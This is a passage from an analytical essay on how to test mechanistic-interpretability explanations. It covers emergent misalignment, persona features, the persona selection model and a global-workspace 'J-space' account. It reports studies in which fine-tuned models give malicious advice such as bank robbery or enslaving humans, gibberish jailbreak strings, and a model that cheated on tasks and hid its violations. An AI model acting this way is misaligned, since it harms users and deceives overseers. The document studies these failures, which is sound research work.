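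For each new prompt, Huang and colleagues took the activations that should carry an intermediate result and patched them into prompts they knew the model answered correctly. If the output changed as the mechanism implied, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly. They then altered the prompts, for instance by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. With lira signs, their method scored 0.86, while the model's confidence and an ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt both scored about 0.63.

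The method came first in eight of ten such tests and improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. Its advantage was smaller where researchers knew little about the mechanism. On unaltered multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the model's confidence scored 0.81 and the patching method scored 0.79.

This is better evidence than a fit to old results, because Huang and colleagues tuned their methods on ordinary prompts and tested them on altered ones. But they deliberately chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy, so the scores don't show how well the methods would do on a random sample of unusual prompts. They also found that passing an intervention test does not guarantee good predictions. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but barely predicted whether the answer would be right, probably because the model computed them correctly even when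 it made a mistake later.

### Prediction without causation

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, predicted which rule a model had learned. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to classify strings of brackets. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has equally many opening and closing brackets. Under the other, the brackets must also nest properly. The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither, so a model trained on such strings could learn either rule. The rules give different answers only for strings like "))((", which the researchers kept for testing.

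On the familiar strings, some attention heads singled out the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with such a head had learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so checking for the head would miss them.

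They also compared the heads with two other predictors of the rule, one based on general statistics about attention and the other on only the model's size and training settings. The scores again run from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking.

| Basis for the prediction | New models with familiar settings | New models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
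| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Size and training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The last row shows that anyone who knew how the models were trained could have done better than 0.85 without looking inside them, so that result is not by itself a success for interpretability. The internal evidence becomes useful when the settings are unfamiliar, but even then the general statistics do slightly better than the heads with a clear interpretation.

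Li and colleagues next made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any tracking of brackets. They report that this weakened the nesting rule in models with one type of tracking head and strengthened it in models with another, and conclude that an attention pattern can predict a rule while working against it. However, this result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sort by behaviour on familiar strings, as they did to make the predictions, removing the pattern tends to weaken the rule for both types.

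A second experiment gives a clearer example of a component that predicts a model's behavior without causing it. In 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions, a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule the model would follow, with a score of 0.76. But ablating these heads changed how often the models followed the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

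A one-mechanism claim therefore needs interventions even when its predictions succeed, and interventions on familiar inputs can't replace those predictions. In the bracket models, equalising attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

### Numerical bars fixed beforehand

Researchers can also set in advance a numerical threshold that their explanation must meet. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) did this for a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets of three kinds. McCann described how the model works and set four thresholds for the description. It had to match the model's behaviour and weights, and predict the effects of patching and ablating the model's components. McCann also tested the description on four more copies of the model,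 which had different internal weights but the same input and output weights as the first.

| What the description must match | Bar | Original model | Four other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (difference in output probabilities) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three of four passed |
| Weights (largest average squared difference) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26–0.30 |
| Effects of interventions (correlation) | above 0.99 | above 0.999 | 0.52–0.69 |

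The table combines the patching and ablation criteria, which became the same measurement on the other copies. In the original model, the description missed the behavioural criterion by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reported the miss instead of changing the criterion. The two perfect-looking results in that column mean little, as McCann acknowledges, because the description consisted of the model's own weights with labels attached and so had to match them.

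The interventions passed for a similar reason. McCann had planned to predict their effects with a quick method called attribution patching, but in three of the five copies the predictions were negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann replaced it with integrated gradients, which mathematically equals the measured effect apart from a small approximation error. A threshold set in advance offers no protection if the researcher can later choose a method that is guaranteed to meet it. McCann calls a change in the training method the project's one deviation from the plan, but also reports replacing the prediction method, deriving the description from the trained weights instead of writing it by hand, and using a tenth of the planned test samples, so readers can judge these changes.

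The failures on the other copies led McCann to hypothesize that independently trained models use the same features in rotated coordinates. One conjecture was that searching for a rotation to align both weights and activations would finally meet the threshold for matching weights. The search failed on every pair of models. The best result was about 0.28, which is 280 times the threshold, and including the activations made both matches worse.

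McCann then tested the rotation hypothesis on nine Pythia models with about 70 million parameters each. An autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed the others' activations worse than a constant guess in most layers. After a rotation, it reproduced 85–99% of the variation. One of McCann's own controls weakens the case for calling this a successful novel prediction. On the small bracket models, random noise with the same averages and correlations as real activations scored 94–98%, compared with 98–99% for the rotated activations. A high score may therefore show only that the rotation matched these broad statistics. In the Pythia models, the activity of individual features matched only moderately after rotation, with average correlations between 0.25 and 0.44.

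### What should carry over to another model

If the deference group predicts that other chat models will have the same mechanism, it needs to define "the same" before examining them. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways a mechanism might carry over from one model to another. The right-hand column applies them to the deference direction.

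| Axis | Prediction for another model |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some direction has the same effects on behaviour |
| Positional | It lies at a similar depth |
| Developmental | It forms at a similar stage of training |
| Relational | It interacts in the same way with other parts of the model |
| Configurational | It occupies a corresponding region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott regards the functional axis as the minimum requirement and the others as further evidence. But having several axes also gives researchers more freedom to choose which one to emphasise after they see their results. They can emphasise function if they find a similar direction at a different depth, or position if they find an unrelated direction at the same depth.

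To try out the scheme, Trott examined attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds for each model. In all four sizes, the heads appeared at around step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens. Their location was much less consistent. Even among copies of the smallest model, the strongest head formed sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier, and their heads attended more strongly to the preceding token.

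So a prediction about timing would have succeeded here, while one about position would often have failed. Trott chose a simple mechanism and closely related models to see whether anything generalises in the easiest case. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's output. A deference mechanism would probably vary more, particularly between chat models from companies that train them differently.

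### Automated searches for mechanisms

Each explanation used to take weeks of work, which limited how many a research group could try. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a system of AI agents that proposes mechanisms, runs experiments, checks the results and revises its hypotheses. It draws on 13,000 studies of how AI models work and a library of 32 methods.

In a Pythia model with about a billion parameters, Mechanist found an attention head that helps report other people's beliefs. For example, if a prompt states that James wrongly believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, the model has to keep the real location separate from what James thinks. Ablating this head lowered accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34% but hardly changed the model's general ability to predict text. Ablating three other heads lowered accuracy on factual questions from 78% to 21%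 and raised accuracy on other people's beliefs to 100%. Ablating random heads had little effect. The deference group needs this kind of selective evidence. Wang and colleagues report similar heads in OLMo, a separate family of models.

The search procedure still makes the evidence harder to judge. Mechanist revises and reruns its work until the conclusions pass its checks or the budget runs out. If a false conclusion has a 5% chance of passing on each of ten independent attempts, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. Mechanist's checks include trying other methods, datasets and models, which should make a false pass less likely, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of one.

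The number of hypotheses matters in the same way. In a test of how varied its ideas were, Mechanist generated 140 hypotheses in each of four research areas. If 140 loose explanations like the one in the earlier example were each tested against the same ten new findings, and they succeeded or failed independently, the probability that at least one would fit nine or more would be 21%. For all 560, it would be 61%, so a result that would be striking for one explanation chosen in advance would be more likely than not to turn up by luck.

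Wang and colleagues also gave Mechanist the main claims of 16 published papers and asked it to test them without seeing the papers. Human experts scored its experimental design at 83% and its analysis of results at 87%, higher than two other AI systems. But because all the claims had been published, the test doesn't show much about how often Mechanist would support a false claim. Adding some plausible but false claims would measure this directly.

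Automated research also has an advantage over human research, because software can keep a complete record. Mechanist stores its proposals, results and revisions in files, whereas few people could say how many directions they considered before choosing one. Researchers using such a system could report how many explanations it tried, and could withhold a set of findings from it until the search had finished.

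A competition can enforce that separation. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which teams predict whether a model that solves a difficult mathematics problem will still succeed when the organisers alter the problem. Teams can study the models' internal activity on 150 problems, but the organisers keep another 30 private, run submissions offline on their own computers, and limit how often each team can try. In early trials on one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The deference group could do the equivalent by giving its direction, label and thresholds to researchers who had collected new findings about chat models but not yet published them.

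## Test case: personas as the explanation of how training generalises

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

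Fine-tuning a model on bad advice can make it broadly misaligned, just as fine-tuning it on bad code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment every time. When a user asked the version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

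Anna Soligo and colleagues report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this. In February 2026, three researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an account that would explain this and several other surprising results.

### The persona selection model

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, when it learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To do this well, it has to predict what particular people and fictional characters would write. Post-training, which developers use to turn the model into a chat assistant, then selects one character, the Assistant, and refines it. Marks and colleagues do not claim the idea is new, and others had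 discussed it since at least 2022.

The account treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, roughly as in Bayes' theorem:

P(character | answer) = P(answer | character) × P(character) / P(answer)

Training a model on an answer makes characters who would have given that answer more probable. Someone who plants security flaws in a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious or sarcastic, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like such a person. The same reasoning would explain the deference group's findings. A model that learns to give way in disputes becomes more like a person who gives way, who probably flatters authors too.

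The formula can also yield the opposite result. Suppose the only candidates are a saboteur (1% probability) and a careless programmer (99%). If the saboteur is twice as likely to write each flawed program, ten independent programs raise the probability of the saboteur to 91%. If the saboteur is half as likely to write them, perhaps because saboteurs hide their flaws better, that probability falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the fine-tuned models had stayed harmless, a supporter could have explained that result by saying that most insecure code comes from careless people.

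Supporters can reply that the training examples are too blatant for that. Roughly a sixth of them include an unrequested command that lets every user of the computer change a file. This reply is reasonable, but it came after the result. Before seeing the results for a new dataset, researchers could tell the pre-trained model that a saboteur, a careless programmer or a joker is answering, and measure the probability it assigns to each training answer. They would then have to use the account to predict which datasets cause misalignment, and of what kind.

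### Which findings shaped the account

The table sorts the main findings that Marks and colleagues discuss by their relation to the persona account.

| Finding | Explanation on the persona account | Relation to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bad training causes broad misalignment (2025) | People who do one bad thing tend to do others | Built partly on it |
| Training on archaic bird names makes a model answer as if in the 19th century (2025) | People who used those names lived then | Built partly on it |
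| Asking for the insecure code prevents broad misalignment (2025) | A flaw that the user requested is no sign of malice | Fits it |
| Models act on written statements about themselves (2023, 2025) | Such statements are also evidence about the Assistant | Fits it |
| Chat models describe themselves as human | Most characters in the training text are human | Fits it |
| Descriptions of bad AI in pre-training text make assistants worse (2026) | The Assistant draws on the AI characters in that text | Close to a prediction |

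One of the account's authors has said in discussion that emergent misalignment was part of what led to the belief in personas, so that finding can't also count as a test of it. The bird-name result also strengthened the belief, and it is harder to explain without personas, because a model that had learned the old names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, and few people alive today write like that.

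The third finding, called inoculation prompting, has another possible explanation. A request for insecure code makes the model more likely to write it even before training starts, so training has less to change. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could compare the request with a meaningless word that the model has already learned to associate with insecure code, adjusting the prompts until both make insecure code equally probable. On the persona account, only the request should prevent broad misalignment, because the meaningless word gives the model no acceptable reason to write insecure code.

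The next two findings provide weaker support. In a 2023 experiment, a model was trained on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and then responded in German when told to act as Pangolin. The ability to connect a fact about a name with an instruction that uses the name is enough to explain this result. Human-like self-description provides even weaker support. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when a user asked why humans crave sugar, but most text on the subject uses that phrase, and a model could copy it without simulating anyone.

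The last finding, from Tice and colleagues, is that descriptions of well-behaved AI in the training text improve the finished assistant. Their paper appeared after Marks and colleagues had finished their draft, in which they recommended adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training text. This is the closest thing to a successful prediction. But Anthropic had already trained models on such stories, and anyone who thinks that models imitate descriptions of AI would have expected the same result.

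### Explaining the awkward cases

Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that no human-like character would show. Their general explanation is that the language model is simulating the Assistant badly.

Chat models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues compare these errors to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong or may not know better, and the persona account allows for both. An error would count against the account only if the words served some purpose other than portraying the character. Marks and colleagues favour the second explanation for the miscounted letters, that the model itself cannot count them correctly. Researchers can test this by having the model write dialogue for a spelling teacher. If the teacher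 counts correctly, that explanation is wrong. A supporter of the persona account could then say that the model portrays the Assistant as a character who makes this mistake, so the test is useful only if supporters commit to one explanation beforehand.

When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues guess that the model combines two incompatible expectations of the Assistant: that it says no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and that it is knowledgeable. This guess is easy to test separately. If it is right, the contradiction should disappear when the user rules out a trick, and other characters should not share the bias towards "no". If every character begins with "no", the bias is a habit of the language model and has little to do with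 the Assistant.

The hardest case is strings of near-gibberish, found by automatic search, that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues compare such a string to a drug that intoxicates a story's author. The string forces the answer to open with something like "Sure", and the model then continues as a compliant character would. Independent evidence supports the second step, since users can often get harmful answers just by writing the compliant opening themselves. Researchers could check the first step by keeping the string but forcing the answer to open with a refusal. If the first step is right, the model should go on refusing. The further claim that the model simulates the Assistant throughout can't yet be tested, because Marks and colleagues don't specify a measurement that would show it had stopped.

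The account's proponents offer all of this as hypotheses and report no tests of it. They allow that a model can drop the Assistant altogether, as when a user asks it to repeat one word endlessly and it eventually produces text resembling its training data. Human-like behaviour therefore counts as support for the account, while strange behaviour can be explained as the model playing the Assistant badly or not playing it at all. Gould and Lewontin made the same complaint about explanations in biology that appeal to trade-offs. The account would be easier to refute if its proponents specified in advance which inputs should produce which result.

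### Whether anything lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. On one view, which they illustrate with a masked monster called a shoggoth, the language model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. On the opposite view, the language model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the persona account does not predict how coherent a persona will be after fine-tuning.

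One experiment shows how little we can conclude from the existing evidence. A user tells the model that they will give it a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stops before the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. It favoured the outcome that led to the more pleasant task across 50 versions of the message, while the pre-trained model it came from usually gave each outcome about 50%.

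A pure text predictor would not behave like this, since the words are the user's, not the Assistant's. The language model itself may prefer the dice problem (the shoggoth view), or the Assistant's traits may leak into other characters (the operating-system view). Ablating the features associated with the Assistant could help to distinguish these explanations. If the preference disappeared, that would favour leakage. If it survived, it would more probably come from something other than the persona.

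### Features for villains and features for assistants

The best internal evidence comes from OpenAI, where Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o's activations on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment. Steering the original model with the strongest of these made it malicious, and steering the misaligned models against it suppressed their misalignment. They named this feature "toxic persona" because it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones.

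The feature could also serve as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while ordinary tests didn't detect misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their effects, so the effects alone are weaker evidence than they would be for features chosen in advance. The quotations are better evidence because they weren't used to choose the features. But the label fits some features better than others. Several respond to sarcasm, one to understatement and one to first-person narrative.

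Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on four open models and used random features as a control in three of them. They selected 126 features by their descriptions, and 25 of these caused misalignment when used for steering. In the three models with a control, the selected features produced misaligned answers 2.2–4.6% of the time on average, against 0.06–0.2% for random features from the same lists. The strongest feature reached 62%, compared with 35% for fine-tuning. However, a feature that was effective at causing misalignment was not necessarily effective at reducing it, so some of these features may contribute little to misalignment that arises without steering.

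They also looked for the source of the features in a million web documents. The documents that activated them most were often about villains and domination. Training the Assistant to recite such text mostly didn't bring out misaligned personas, as one might expect it to if the text had taught the model those personas. Fine-tuning on human-written documents, each paired with a matching question, produced at most 4.58% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that case were incoherent. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same documents produced 10.42%, compared with 3.96% for questions and answers based on random documents. So the villainous content matters, but the persona account doesn't explain why it has so much more effect when written in a chat model's own style.

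OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activity fell most during the same fine-tuning. Many respond to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text. The one that fell furthest is strongly active on the marker that opens each assistant message. Restoring its activity brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherent answers also below 1%. But suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it malicious. OpenAI therefore distinguishes features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it.

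The persona account can explain this if choosing a new character means dropping the old one, but the result still rules out the simplest claim, that one toxic feature explains everything. The misbehaviour also varies. Steering with the toxic-persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a mix of faults that matched the effect of any single feature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) found similar variety across eight models and 13 datasets, including among models with similar overall rates of misalignment.

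### One mechanism for advice, perhaps another for code

Some fine-tuned models do share parts of a mechanism. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they picked the five of 368 attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction, and three of the five were the same in all three copies. When they replaced the output of the five heads with that of the original model, misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, the financial figure was 55.3%. They tested the replacements on only nine prompts, and the three models share a base model and have similar training data.

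Less similar data give a different result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions in copies of an Olmo model trained on different data. The average cosine was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.28%. If a single direction caused emergent misalignment in both models, either ablation should have reduced the misaligned answers. The persona account can allow for several bad characters, but it then has to specify which data select which character.

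### A shift that harmless fine-tuning also causes

An exploratory comparison of several open models suggests another reason for caution. Researchers had each model play between 48 and 200 roles, averaged its activations for each role, and measured how these averages moved after narrow fine-tuning. Most of the movement was a single shift shared across roles. The same thing happened in a model that stayed well behaved after fine-tuning. That model serves the same purpose as the null controls described earlier, because someone who had looked only at misaligned models could have mistaken a general effect of fine-tuning for the arrival of a bad persona.

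Steering against the shared shift nevertheless reduced misalignment in Qwen models, though not in Llama models. Steering against a direction can therefore reduce a problem even when the direction isn't specific to that problem. The Assistant role moved further than the typical role, and the gap was larger in the more misaligned models, which is more specific evidence. This pattern is still weak, because each model family had only three to five fine-tuned versions.

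### The Assistant in 31 languages

Earlier researchers defined an "Assistant axis" as the direction from a model's average activity when it plays other roles to its activity as the default Assistant, and measured it in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, measured it separately in 31 languages in one model, Qwen3-32B. The cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743.

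Measurement noise can't explain the low figures. Two English measurements had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili measurements had a cosine of 0.886. If the two languages shared one true direction and the noise were independent, the cosine between an English and a Swahili measurement should be about √(0.969 × 0.886), or 0.93.

Marks and colleagues claim that post-training makes some characters more probable than others and that context can change which one appears, not that the Assistant is a single consistent character. Yoo and colleagues suggest that text in different languages may portray assistants differently. Another possibility is that the model is worse at playing roles in languages it has seen less often. Judges rated 82% of its role-playing answers in widely used languages as fully in character, but only 38% in the least used ones. Chinese doesn't fit this second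 explanation well, since it is common on the web and its cosine with English is only 0.62.

Using a language's own axis instead of the English one has made little practical difference so far. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant during an attempt to make it misbehave, steering along the language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis. To test the persona explanation, researchers would need to know how the training text in each language portrays assistants and predict the differences from that.

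### Emotions or situations in Claude Mythos Preview

If the Assistant is a human-like character, a model may also represent something like the character's emotions. Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Mythos Preview and published the results in the model's April 2026 system card, a safety report. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out an apparent tension between two of the system card's analyses.

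In one analysis, activity along a "desperation" direction rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even when the shortcut was a cheat. This suggests that negative emotion leads to misbehaviour. In the other analysis, however, steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering towards negative ones made them rarer.

Peiris proposes that the model represents situations, such as having few options left or being watched, and that the emotion directions pick these up because people describe situations in emotional language. The desperation reading would then fall when the model finds a way forward because doing so changes its situation. A third set of episodes, in which the model hid its own violations, could separate the two explanations. For these, the system card reports autoencoder features such as "avoiding suspicion",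 but no emotion readings. If the emotion directions were flat while those features were active, emotions would not explain the concealment.

Desperation and caution are both unpleasant but affect people's behaviour differently, so the tension is not a contradiction. Peiris rightly objects that assigning a different emotion to each episode makes the emotional account hard to refute, but someone can assign a different situation to each episode just as easily. The proposed test is valuable because it could produce evidence against the emotional account, though even a flat reading would not prove that situations drive the other episodes.

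### Explanations without a persona

One rival explanation is that fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues showed that training a model to stop refusing requests in a narrow area can also cause emergent misalignment. OpenAI's protective features fit this explanation too. But Wang and colleagues found about as much emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. That version was not broadly malicious before fine-tuning, as it should have been if missing safeguards were the whole explanation.

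In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier report on the same project, Soligo and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice while penalising changes to their other answers. These models behaved normally outside medicine, so a model can learn the narrow behaviour alone. The researchers found that the general solution is more stable and efficient, which they offer as an explanation of why training favours it.

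Personas might make the general solution efficient, but so could any direction that changes many behaviours at once. To test this, researchers could train a model so that two unrelated habits, such as rhyming and underestimating distances, depend on one direction, then fine-tune it on rhymes alone. If its distance estimates shrank as readily as models become malicious after training on bad advice, a shared direction would be enough to explain the generalisation. A supporter of the persona account could call the two habits a persona, but the word would then mean only "traits that change together".

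Li and colleagues make the strongest case against the persona explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's activations before fine-tuning. The nearer a prompt was, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Switching the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content the same, cut misalignment by about half.

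They then compared fine-tuned models with models told to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.75 in the fine-tuned models but −0.08 in the instructed ones, and they conclude that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. However, the −0.08 average combines very different correlations, including −0.66 for Olmo and +0.69 for Gemma. All these correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer that worked best, so they overstate how well distance predicts malice in a single answer.

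A persona that a model learned from advice questions might also appear mainly in response to similar questions, so the persona account can accommodate the effect of distance. But distance yielded a numerical forecast before fine-tuning, and the persona account has not yet yielded one. Distance alone, however, doesn't explain why training on wrong medical advice should lead to plans for robbery instead of more wrong advice.

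An experiment could test the two accounts against each other. Researchers would write two sets of equally harmful answers to the same prompts, one seemingly from a careless adviser and the other from a malicious one, and fine-tune a model on each. Li and colleagues' main measure of distance uses only the prompts, so the distances would be identical for both sets. If distance explains the generalisation, the two models should be about equally malicious on unrelated questions. On the persona account, the model trained on the malicious adviser's answers should be much more malicious.

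## Test case: a workspace in language models as the explanation of report and reasoning

The proponents of the persona account published it without tests. In July 2026, another group at Anthropic published a similarly ambitious claim with dozens of experiments. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words, and that it uses the same set to hold things in mind, reason silently and make information available for many different tasks.

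The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processors that run in parallel and largely in isolation. A few items at a time enter a shared workspace that all the processors can read, and these are the items that people can report and reason about. The theory is best known as an account of consciousness, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and readers can judge the claim about mechanism without settling that question.

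### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

A language model's residual stream is the running total of its layers' outputs. After the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* converts this total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores show what the model is likely to write next. Activations at earlier layers are harder to interpret because later layers will still transform them.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an earlier activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. For a given prompt, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* would change the final activations at that token and at each later token *t′*. The matrix of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They average it over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

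J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average matrix and then apply the model's own final step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

Here "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words. In one example, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the top word across a range of layers was "orange".

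Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency to say "orange" from an activation's effect in one prompt. But it can also hide effects. If a small change raises a word's score by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average effect is zero.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. There are more of these vectors than dimensions, so a mixture of enough of them could match any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as all the points that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few vectors, typically no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and these components account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of the activation lies along each of the two vectors, exchange the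 amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

### One property to choose by, four to test

Gurnee and colleagues chose the J-lens vectors only because these vectors dispose the model to say particular words. They then tested whether the same vectors also respond to instructions, carry the intermediate steps of reasoning, serve many different tasks, and play little part in routine processing.

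This design is stronger than collecting findings that fit, because the J-lens formula fixes the vector for "spider" before anyone asks how many legs a spider has. A model could have used one representation for saying "spider" and another for working out the number of legs, in which case the reasoning test would have failed. The reasoning results are therefore use-novel, as Mercury's orbit was for general relativity.

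In that test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens but not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

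Swapping the unspoken step, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, such as "8". If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" vector contains some of the "8" vector, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

To compare the J-space with the rest of the model's activity, the researchers found a direction for each unspoken step without using the lens. They split each direction into a J-space component, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they held the relevant J-space activity fixed, swapping the remainder worked in only 6%. I think this is the best evidence for the one-mechanism claim. The formula made it likely that J-lens vectors would influence the model's reports, but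 it didn't make it likely that they would affect silent reasoning more than the much larger remainder.

The evidence that one vector serves many tasks is weaker. The researchers tested this by, for example, swapping France for China in separate prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 functions like these, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, especially numbers.

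### Spanish, French and the length of a line

If the J-space is a workspace for flexible thought, some behaviours should not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all these tasks, but changing it affected only the reports and inferences. The pattern was much the same across eight passages.

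General damage would be unlikely to change the model's answer from Márquez to Hugo while leaving its Spanish prose intact. However, the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still use the unaltered activations at the passage to continue it.

A second experiment avoids this problem because the swap covered every token. The model read text with lines of a fixed length and had to track that length to break its own lines in the right place. While it continued the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned lengths in the forties into lengths in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of that number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model evidently tracked the length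 in every case, but used the J-space only to answer questions about it.

### Ablating the J-space

A swap might work through a route the model doesn't ordinarily use, as the misleading patch in GPT-2 did. Ablation tests whether the model depends on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was likely to output next, and measured performance on 14 tasks.

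Even the heaviest ablation hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment and grammar judgments, or finding an answer in a passage. But accuracy fell to near zero on questions that required an unspoken step. The model's analogies, summaries, translations, sonnets and trivia answers became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

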